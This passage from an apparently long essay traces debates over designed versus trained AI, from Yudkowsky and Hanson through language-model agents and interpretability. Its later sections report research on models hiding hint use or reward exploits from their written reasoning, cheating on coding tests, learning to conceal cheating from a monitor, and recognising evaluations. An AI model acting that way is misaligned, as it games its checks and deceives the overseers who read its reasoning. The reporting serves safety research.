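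He also argued from the size of the genome. Genes can specify every connection among a worm's few hundred neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, which is less than one bit for every 12,000 connections. Yudkowsky had used the same figure in his debate with Hanson to argue that a small program could be intelligent. A genome of that size can't list the connections one by one, but it has plenty of room to specify specialised regions.

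One reader thought Cannell had neglected the evidence for specialised brain regions. They appear in the same places in different people, and damage to one of them can leave somebody permanently unable to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. The reader added that every fashionable AI technique attracts people who claim the brain works that way, and that nobody had clear evidence of backpropagation in the brain. Deep learning also needed millions of examples where a person needs a few, which suggests that people start with more built-in knowledge.

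Cannell replied that damage to a region destroys whatever it has learned, so face blindness is consistent with both theories. He considered the rewiring experiments decisive evidence about the cortex. They show that cortex is far more flexible than a strict modular theory allows, but the rewired ferrets' poorer sight and the abilities of newborn animals mean that a good deal of structure could still be inherited.

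In Cannell's account, the brain has parts with different functions. The cortex supplies general-purpose modules, the hippocampus works like a database, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn which modules should send signals to which. With 100 modules, there are 100², or 10,000, possible connections to switch on and off. A control layer that linked each of these to every other would need 10,000², or 100 million, weights, so the real arrangement is probably much sparser. A designer following this account would still choose an architecture but would let training determine the contents of the modules.

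This changed the safety plan. Cannell argued that if training determines nearly everything about a mind, people should control the mind by controlling its training. He proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds and testing each design first in a world without computers, where it could do the least damage. The AI would not know it was in a simulation, and its thoughts would be recorded automatically in searchable logs. This resembles Wang's idea of education, with an examination before graduation. Cannell accepted that somebody still had to work out how an AI acquires good values.

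A single graphics processor could then run a network with about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. The brain has about 10,000 times as many of each, and Cannell thought a large organisation might soon be able to close that gap. He concluded that recent evidence favoured Hanson's view that future AIs would get their abilities "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

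Cannell was right that data and computing power were important, but wrong about the form the systems would take. Developers trained AIs on enormous amounts of human writing instead of raising them in virtual worlds, and they used the transformer, a type of network that owes little to neuroscience. So his critic was also right to be wary of inferring how brains work from whichever AI method is succeeding.

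### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He argued that building in researchers' knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computers get cheaper, and search or learning on a larger scale overtakes the systems built that way.

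Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how good players understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of a mind are too complicated to write down, so people should build in only the methods that can discover them.

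These examples are stronger evidence against hand-written knowledge than against explicit structure as a whole. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search procedure and could explain every part of it. Sutton also acknowledged that vision networks keep a few human ideas, such as convolution, which applies one small detector at every position in an image. A three-by-three-pixel detector needs nine weights for a black-and-white image of any size, while a unit connected to every pixel of a thousand-by-thousand image needs a million. People chose this structure, and it makes learning easier without specifying what a cat looks like.

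On Sutton's account, Cyc was the wrong kind of project from the beginning. His argument applies less directly to Yudkowsky's 2002 design, in which the AI would learn its own concepts. But that design still required people to work out how concepts, imagination and deliberation fit together, and developers built systems with much more general abilities without working that out.

### Did scale win by itself?

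By late 2026 trained networks write software, converse fluently, solve open problems in mathematics and are formidable at attacking and defending computer systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the various techniques used to develop these abilities mostly draw on what a network has already acquired in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text, even though from afar it might look as if engineers had built the abilities one at a time.

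OpenAI measures progress in pretraining by how well the network predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A fairly small improvement in prediction accompanied a large change in what trained networks could do. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities they assigned to the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

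In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan gives reasons to doubt that this is a complete victory for scale. He pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The technology site ITHome reported his comparison of several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

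| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but has only the third-highest score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from OpenAI's graph that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so the table doesn't separate the effect of new ideas from that of scale. It does show that better text prediction was not the only way to improve the models.

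Total training compute provides stronger evidence. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported, and some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶/36, or about 3 × 10²⁴, two years later.

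So ideas mattered a great deal, but they were seldom the kind the early designers were looking for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the clearest example, the transformer, which replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage grows as networks get larger, so the idea and the computing power each make the other more valuable. In 2022, researchers made another improvement when they found that they had been dividing their computing power badly between bigger networks and more data. Neither advance revealed how the finished system represents a concept or a goal.

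Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stays the same, and ten times as fast if computing power also grows tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, but there is a clear reason to include computing power, since researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even while arguing that algorithms had contributed more.

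The success therefore came from general learning methods as well as scale, and researchers kept improving those methods through many experiments, as Hanson might have expected. The transformer is closer to the kind of powerful insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but its inventors did not need a theory of intelligence to find it.

### MIRI looks for a different foundation

In 2017, before most of this had happened, MIRI started looking for a replacement for the method behind these networks. That method is gradient descent, which adjusts each weight using the slope that backpropagation calculates:

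new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If the slope for some weight is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.02.

In 2018 MIRI said its new programme aimed to find foundations for optimisation "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". These would have to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but would not need to be as fast or as easy to use. MIRI also wanted to identify parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to GOFAI. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, and recruited engineers as well as mathematicians. They warned that their methods would not be able to distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon.

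MIRI no longer assumed that people had to understand intelligence to build it. Soares, who endorsed the announcement and wrote much of it, observed that evolution had produced general intelligence without understanding it, and that people could do the same with enough gradient descent. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented birth control, so a network might likewise end up pursuing something different from what its training rewarded. MIRI thought that making existing systems more robust would not solve this, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque.

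MIRI first hoped to achieve "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of a ten-year-old, or a good mathematician in 1700, who might ask what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. A modern student avoids this confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares thought researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a task.

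MIRI also decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It was in a hurry and did not want its researchers to spend time explaining half-formed ideas or feel pressure to justify them.

In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions its leaders had been most excited about, and said those leaders were turning much of their attention to finding more promising ones. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how close the researchers came or which obstacles stopped them. A few years' work by a small team is weak evidence that no transparent alternative to gradient descent can exist. But developers who wanted such an alternative in the 2020s had none to use, while methods based on gradient descent improved every year.

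### What had the early essays predicted?

As networks improved, readers went back to Yudkowsky's essays from 2007 and 2008 and disagreed about what he had said. Part of the dispute grew out of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a 2023 reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI would almost certainly end humanity.

Some readers treat the essays as a failed forecast. Yudkowsky had mocked people who were excited about neural networks, and in a comment he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons". He had suggested that brains might perform well because of natural selection, not because they are made of neurons. One critic collected such passages and asked whether anyone who expected the deep learning revolution could plausibly have written them.

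Others answer that he was criticising only the argument from resemblance to the brain, and had praised a robot that ran on artificial neurons. His defenders add that the networks of 2008 were very different from today's, and that only making one of them wider would not have led to AGI.

A third group thinks he was wrong only about timing. They argue that his main complaint was opacity and that hardly anyone in 2008 foresaw how quickly networks would improve. At the time, the field's enthusiasts were celebrating programs that could read handwritten digits.

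One defender went further and suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen the revolution, he might have kept quiet to avoid speeding it up. A critic replied that someone with that worry would more naturally have said nothing about networks than disparaged them. Yudkowsky could also have published a hash of his prediction, a short code that reveals nothing but lets people check the original text later. Without such evidence, it would be odd to credit him with a forecast he did not make.

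The essays themselves are better evidence than memories of later conversations. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic described what Yudkowsky had said on Facebook between about 2016 and 2018. The critic then looked up the old posts and, in January 2026, added a correction saying that the description had got important details wrong.

They support the second reading of his narrow argument. Networks in 2008 already resembled the brain, in the sense he was attacking, as much as they do now, but they were not generally intelligent. Size, data and better methods made the difference. The essays also claim more broadly that an idea for building AI won't work until you know why it will, and this claim turned out to be wrong. The brain analogy was a better guide to what to work on than his advice. He was wrong about more than timing, because he gave readers little reason to expect that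 networks would succeed at any date.

One could defend the broader claim by arguing that gradient descent, not the programmers, builds the finished mind, and that it needs huge amounts of data and computing power because it understands nothing. This fits his 2006 suggestion that hardware can replace understanding. But on this argument, designing without understanding is expensive rather than impossible, and companies turned out to be willing to pay for the data and computing power.

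Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) lists other predictions. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Around 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that he had a deeper theory than *Levels of Organization*, which might let a handful of brilliant programmers build such an AI. In the debate with Hanson he still pictured a small team in a basement with a few new insights and little computing power. Readers pointed out that the institute had called its dates "only a guess", and Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable examples and not properly read *Levels of Organization*. His list is therefore a poor measure of Yudkowsky's overall judgement. But Yudkowsky was wrong about who would lead the field and what they would need, and Hanson, who did not foresee deep learning either,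 came closer.

Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about opacity has held up much better. Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside networks, but not enough to say in general why a large model does what it does. He next turned to the separate question of whether this makes such a model unsafe.

### Grown, not designed

In 2023 Yudkowsky told a TED audience that between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer might be enough to produce AI smarter than humanity. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as "grown" because engineers understand the training process, much as a farmer knows how to plant and water, but don't choose what develops inside the AI.

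*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, defends the older belief that people could understand intelligence if they worked at it long enough. It argues that scientists have often been wrong to declare something beyond explanation. Lord Kelvin, for example, still thought in 1903 that living things depended on a special vital principle. It also argues that researchers have already solved some puzzles about thinking, such as how to say precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another or how strongly a piece of evidence supports it.

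The most interesting reason is that intelligence is reusable. Brains that evolved when people made handaxes later designed nuclear reactors, without evolving a new region to do it, so there must be some regularity for scientists to find. This is a good argument, but it fits Cannell's learning machine better than the collection of evolved parts in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. If the regularity lies mostly in how brains learn, people could understand it perfectly and still be unable to read what a particular brain has learned.

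Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this for language models. A model might produce the same behaviour through many different mechanisms, and there may be no short description of how it works. They compare it to a burning log. Nobody can predict where each ember will fly, but chemists know what fire is and engineers can control it. They contrast such models with Deep Blue, whose programmers could inspect any piece of code and say what it did. Deep Blue shows that a superhuman program can be fully understandable, but it could only play chess, so it doesn't show that anyone could write a general intelligence by hand.

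They think the danger comes from building superintelligence without a science of intelligence. They call current AI alchemy, as Yudkowsky did in 2008. They add that their warning would stand even if intelligence were impossible to understand, since an incomprehensible machine could still kill people. In their view, understanding intelligence would offer a way to build superintelligence safely later, after an international halt.

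The comparison with alchemy is only partly fair, because developers can now forecast quite well how a network's loss will fall. They are much worse at forecasting what the network will then be able to do. Pachocki, who develops such networks at OpenAI, expects new transformative abilities when their loss reaches about 0.7 but says he doesn't know what those abilities will be. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by growing an AI.

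Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the conclusion had not changed when the technology did. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to craft an AI by hand, and argued that its values would go wrong as it improved itself. The book now treats the fact that nobody crafts AIs by hand as evidence that their values will go wrong. Collier reasoned that the method can't be what matters if both methods lead to disaster.

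This is a fair complaint about how the book presents its case, but the early argument was slightly different. Yudkowsky thought a hand-designed AI would be dangerous unless its builders had a theory of how to make it keep the right goal, and that opaque methods ruled out such a theory. On that view, the success of trained networks removed the one route he had considered potentially safe. This gave him a reason to become more pessimistic, though not necessarily nearly certain.

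Collier also argued that training might make AIs less alien. Networks learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and their failures have often had ordinary explanations. Chatbots, for example, flatter people because flattery keeps users coming back. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to end his marriage, but developers found ways to make such responses rare. Collier agreed that these methods might not work on much more capable systems. She thought the book's stronger claim, that people will get only one real attempt, required a sudden jump in ability, whereas progress had been fast but fairly continuous. Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't depend on such a jump.

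Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal to Collier's review, a critic of the book disagreed mostly with its certainty. The critic would have accepted that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. The opacity of trained networks supports that claim much better than the one in the book's title, because not knowing a system's goals is a reason to think it might be dangerous but doesn't prove that it will be.

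Recent tests are inconclusive. According to ITHome, Kaplan noted that larger Claude models scored lower for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's automated tests, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is what one would expect from Collier's argument. But more capable models are also better at noticing that they are being tested, so part of the improvement may be models behaving well because they recognise the test. Pachocki expects the main current ways of auditing models to become less reliable as pretraining improves.

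He therefore proposed a rule that echoes the old demand to understand AI before building it. Companies would agree not to cross a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Kaplan shared the aim but thought that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and might push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. He preferred to combine checks, including tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

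## Explicit structure around and inside trained models, 2019–2026

By the time Pachocki and Kaplan were arguing about how to pace the training of large models, developers routinely placed such models inside ordinary programs that stored notes, ran tools and decided when to call the model again. A language-model agent is such a program together with the model inside it. People can read the program, so designed structure returned to AI, this time around a trained model.

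### One cycle of a language-model agent

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, described these agents in terms borrowed from Soar and other older designs. They began with production systems in their original form, from 1943, when the logician Emil Post used them to rewrite strings of symbols. The rule

XYZ → XWZ

turns the string XYZ into XWZ. A language model does something similar with text. Given a prompt X, it adds a continuation Y with some probability:

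X → XY, with probability P(Y | X)

Sumers and colleagues compared a trained language model to a huge collection of production rules that nobody wrote. In their framework, CoALA, they proposed surrounding the model with memories and a decision cycle, as Soar's designers had done with their rules.

A language model by itself retains no information between calls. In CoALA, the surrounding program therefore has a working memory that lasts between calls, and three long-term memories. Episodic memory holds past experiences, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds skills, some in the agent's code and some in the model's weights.

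Suppose the household robot runs on such an agent. Ben asks it for a cup while Anna is drinking from one on the sofa.

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "Anna is on the sofa, drinking from a cup" enters working memory, next to the goal "bring Ben a cup" | A trained vision model |
| Retrieval | The program finds two notes: "Anna objected on Tuesday when I took her cup" and "clean cups are in the kitchen cupboard" | A search routine |
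| Proposal | The program puts the goal, observation and notes into a prompt, and the reply lists two options: take Anna's cup or get one from the cupboard | The language model |
| Evaluation | The program asks for a score for each option and gets 0.1 for Anna's cup and 0.8 for the cupboard | The language model |
| Selection | The program picks the higher score | One line of code |
| Execution | The robot goes to the cupboard | Control software |

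The camera then supplies a new observation and the cycle starts again. The agent can also choose to learn instead of acting, for example by saving a note that Anna drinks tea on the sofa in the mornings.

With a language model, nobody has to write the condition about people that the robot with three production rules lacked, because the model's training text contains plenty about people and their drinks. Sumers and colleagues thought the older architectures had lost popularity partly because they worked only where people could describe the world in logical statements, and partly because they needed many rules in advance. A language model eases both problems, but an observer can't point to a rule that explains why the model gave Anna's cup a score of 0.1.

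Many real agents use only part of this cycle. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, retrieves no notes. For each of its 551 skills, a language model estimates how useful the skill would be, and a second trained system estimates how likely it is to succeed. The robot multiplies the two scores and picks the skill with the highest product. If no cup is within reach, "pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, giving 0.06. "Go to the table" might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot goes to the table.

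Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, has a more elaborate memory. When a program it writes for a task works, it saves the program as a named skill that later programs can use. Its skill for fighting zombies, for instance, can call its skill for making a stone sword. Like chunking in Soar, this saves the agent from having to solve the same problem twice.

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions. They warned that writing to procedural memory was much riskier than saving facts or experiences, because it could introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Lenat had met this problem when H59, a heuristic in EURISKO, began crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

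CoALA is a way to describe and plan agents, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it more a design language than a new system. It leaves many decisions to programmers. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for giving no different rules for updating facts and experiences, although it separates the two. If somebody moves the cups, the robot should replace its note about the cupboard, however old the note is. Its memory of Anna's objection on Tuesday could fade, unless it becomes a general rule about not taking people's cups.

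### Goals and plans in plain sentences

In April 2023 Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who had moved into AI safety, argued in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* that such agents might reach general intelligence fairly soon and might be relatively easy to align. The owner gives the agent its goal as a sentence, such as "keep the house tidy without bothering anyone". The agent writes down its subgoals and plans as it works. Before an important action, the program can send the plan to a person or to a separate copy of the model instructed to look for harm. If the goal turns out to be wrong, the owner edits the sentence.

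In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a readable summary of an AI's thoughts, but he had no way to give a program a usable concept of harm. A language model already responds sensibly to most sentences containing the word "harm".

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their example was Generative Agents, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model. Each resident keeps a list of events, retrieves the ones that are recent, important and relevant, and writes conclusions such as "I like to ski now" into long-term memory. One resident, Isabella, invites her neighbours to a Valentine's Day party because her initial description includes a plan to hold one.

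Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that nobody had trained Isabella with rewards for giving parties. Her designers therefore ran no risk of rewarding the wrong thing, or of giving her a goal that only looked right in training. Anyone who reads her memory can predict her behaviour from what she wants and believes, much as they would a person's.

This argument works only if the sentences in memory control what the agent does. Those sentences affect its behavior only through the model, which may have acquired other tendencies in training. The argument was more persuasive in 2023, when developers trained models mainly to predict text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily on long tasks, which brings back the risks that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. An agent's memory may contain the goal "write correct code" while its model has learned to do whatever makes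 the tests pass.

### Drexler's services and Conjecture's software

Before language-model agents existed, Eric Drexler proposed a different kind of structure. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people who wrote about superintelligence had nearly always imagined a single agent with its own goals. AI companies were instead developing services, such as translation. He suggested that a collection of services could do everything people wanted from a general AI if one of them developed new services.

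Self-improvement would then happen across a whole research industry, as better tools helped people and machines develop the next ones, without any tool needing to rewrite itself. This is close to Hanson's position in the UberTool debate, although Drexler expected progress to become very fast.

Drexler accepted that trained networks were opaque and might stay that way. He argued that people could still control them by limiting the task, information and resources each one received. A translation service may need a lot of knowledge about the world to translate well, but it only has to return a text. In designing a bridge, people could use one service to propose plans and another to look for faults, then choose a plan themselves.

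The benefit of dividing the work depends on whether the services fail independently. Say a planning service produces a dangerous plan once in 100 cases and a checking service misses 5% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through in

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

of cases, or one in 2,000. If both run on the same trained model and the flaw that produced the plan also hides it from the checker, the rate could be as high as one in 100. The second copy in Herd's proposal has the same weakness. Drexler thought that developers could readily prevent AI systems from colluding, but he did not claim to have solved the whole problem. He wrote that services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the conditions under which a system of services would begin to act like an agent needed more study.

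Drexler showed that people could organise powerful AI without giving one system broad goals and permissions. Companies built many bounded services, but they also gave general-purpose agents access to email, code and the web because customers wanted to hand over whole jobs.

Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy, proposed "cognitive emulation" in February 2023 and developed the idea into a roadmap for "cognitive software" in late 2024. The company's programmers would build systems from small, tested patterns of calls to a model, much as programmers rely on the features of a programming language. They would use ordinary code wherever they could and confine neural networks to jobs that code does badly, such as recognising a dog. Leahy wanted a theory that could predict which jobs those were, but he didn't expect anyone to find it soon, so the company would have to rely on engineering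 experience.

The plan did not include building superintelligence. Leahy argued that readable parts would let developers notice, before they reached dangerous abilities, that they couldn't be sure how a system would behave, and that they could then decide not to build it. Readers objected that developers often give up readability to gain ability, and that while Conjecture worked carefully, someone else would use the faster method. Leahy agreed that no technical design could prevent this and said governments would have to. Conjecture also still depended on a trained core it did not fully understand. Leahy said the company could not afford to train a new kind of model from scratch, so it was working on how to teach existing models particular facts and predict how they would generalise.

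### Does the written reasoning match the real one?

Sumers and colleagues acknowledged that a model's opacity makes an agent hard to analyse or control. Herd proposed getting around this by reading the text that the model writes while it works. In 2025 several groups tested whether that text accurately describes how the model produced its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the model's written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six environments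 that rewarded wrong answers marked by a telltale sign. The models learned to exploit this in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. A consistent model should answer yes to one question and no to the other, but some gave the same answer to both and supported each with a plausible argument. GPT-4o mini rationalised in this way at a rate of 13%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 0.04%. The models mostly did much better here than the hint experiments would suggest, perhaps because they had no hint to leave out.

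In a third experiment, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. One group of internal features estimated the size of the total, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the columns and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The method it had learned was neither a table of sums nor a procedure anyone had programmed, and would have confused the researchers in Yudkowsky's story "Artificial Addition".

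The written reasoning can still be useful for catching misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test end early. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers also penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

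The experiments may have produced different results because their tasks required different amounts of written reasoning. A model can take a professor's hint into account without writing any steps, but it may be unable to carry out a complicated plan without notes. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a harmful task needed written reasoning, models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with a lot of help, such as detailed instructions from people or repeated practice against that monitor. Reading an agent's notes is therefore useful for catching elaborate misbehaviour, as long as nobody trains the agent to make them look good. It can't rule out a hidden motive, though, and the safety case for language agents depends most on ruling that out.

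### Byrnes's brain and LeCun's world model

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, doubts that language models will lead to the most powerful AI. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he assumes that AGI will eventually work on the same principles as the human brain and asks what would make it safe. Of the later safety researchers, he comes closest to Yudkowsky's 2001 method, because he chooses an architecture first and then works out what could go wrong with its goals.

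Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with no useful knowledge and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reflexes and supplies the rewards. When you think about getting up to make tea, learned predictors estimate how your innate drives would respond to things such as the warmth, the sugar and the effort. The Steering Subsystem combines these estimates. If the result is good, the thought stays and you get up. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

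In an AGI like this, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem, which might be fairly short and readable, while the Learning Subsystem would learn concepts that have no labels. Programmers who want the AGI to care about people's happiness would have to connect a drive they wrote to a concept it learned. Evolution solved some version of this problem, since most people have innate social instincts that respond to learned ideas about their friends. Byrnes is trying to find out how that connection works so that programmers could copy it.

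He also shares Yudkowsky's old expectation of a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he predicted that someone would find a compact learning algorithm that needs surprisingly little computing power, and that going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence would then take very little further work. Language models were still the most capable general systems at the end of 2026, so his theory had not yet been tested on the kind of AI it describes. Even if that kind of AI is never built, his account of how fixed drives attach to learned concepts may apply to other systems that have both.

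LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His main aim was to build more capable AI. The design has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the others to the task. Given a state s and a proposed action a, the world model F predicts the next state:

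sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

The actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost,

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where the cost C has one part that designers fix and another that the system learns. To save effort, the world model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and leaves out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

Parts of this have worked on real robots. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory in 65% to 80% of attempts. The system chose its movements by comparing their predicted results with a picture of the goal. LeCun left Meta soon afterwards and founded the company AMI Labs to develop world models.

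LeCun argues that the fixed costs can act as guardrails, because the system can't choose a plan without taking them into account. The cup robot, for example, could have a high fixed cost for taking a cup from somebody's hand. Like the earlier proof about the robot, this guardrail fails if the robot doesn't detect the hand, and here the robot has to find the hand in the state s, whose contents it learned from video. Soares's diamond-making AI had the same difficulty with carbon atoms, and Byrnes's drives have it with happiness. In all of these designs, people need to find a particular concept inside something that training produced.

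### Neurons that people can read

For several years most researchers thought they could not understand a trained network by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) wrote that individual neurons had turned out not to be natural units for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 together might represent "cat", while neurons 1 and 3 together represent "chair".

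Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into "features" with clearer meanings. Early results on small models were encouraging, but *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts disappointment with the method by 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any text that conveyed awe, or to something seemingly unrelated.

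In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's calculations could be traced with as few ordinary neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder. That October Nick Cammarata, who had helped popularise the theory of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the theory was mostly wrong. Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detected a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

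Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so it would seem unrelated to the first to anyone who hadn't seen the middle step. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

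He called these figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job. In 2023 his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

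The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published support from research at Anthropic. They judged each neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. A neuron's contribution is

contribution = activation × fixed vector

so the input changes the size and sign of the contribution but not which vector it uses. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These look unrelated, but the program is John the Ripper and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

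#### From labels to predictions

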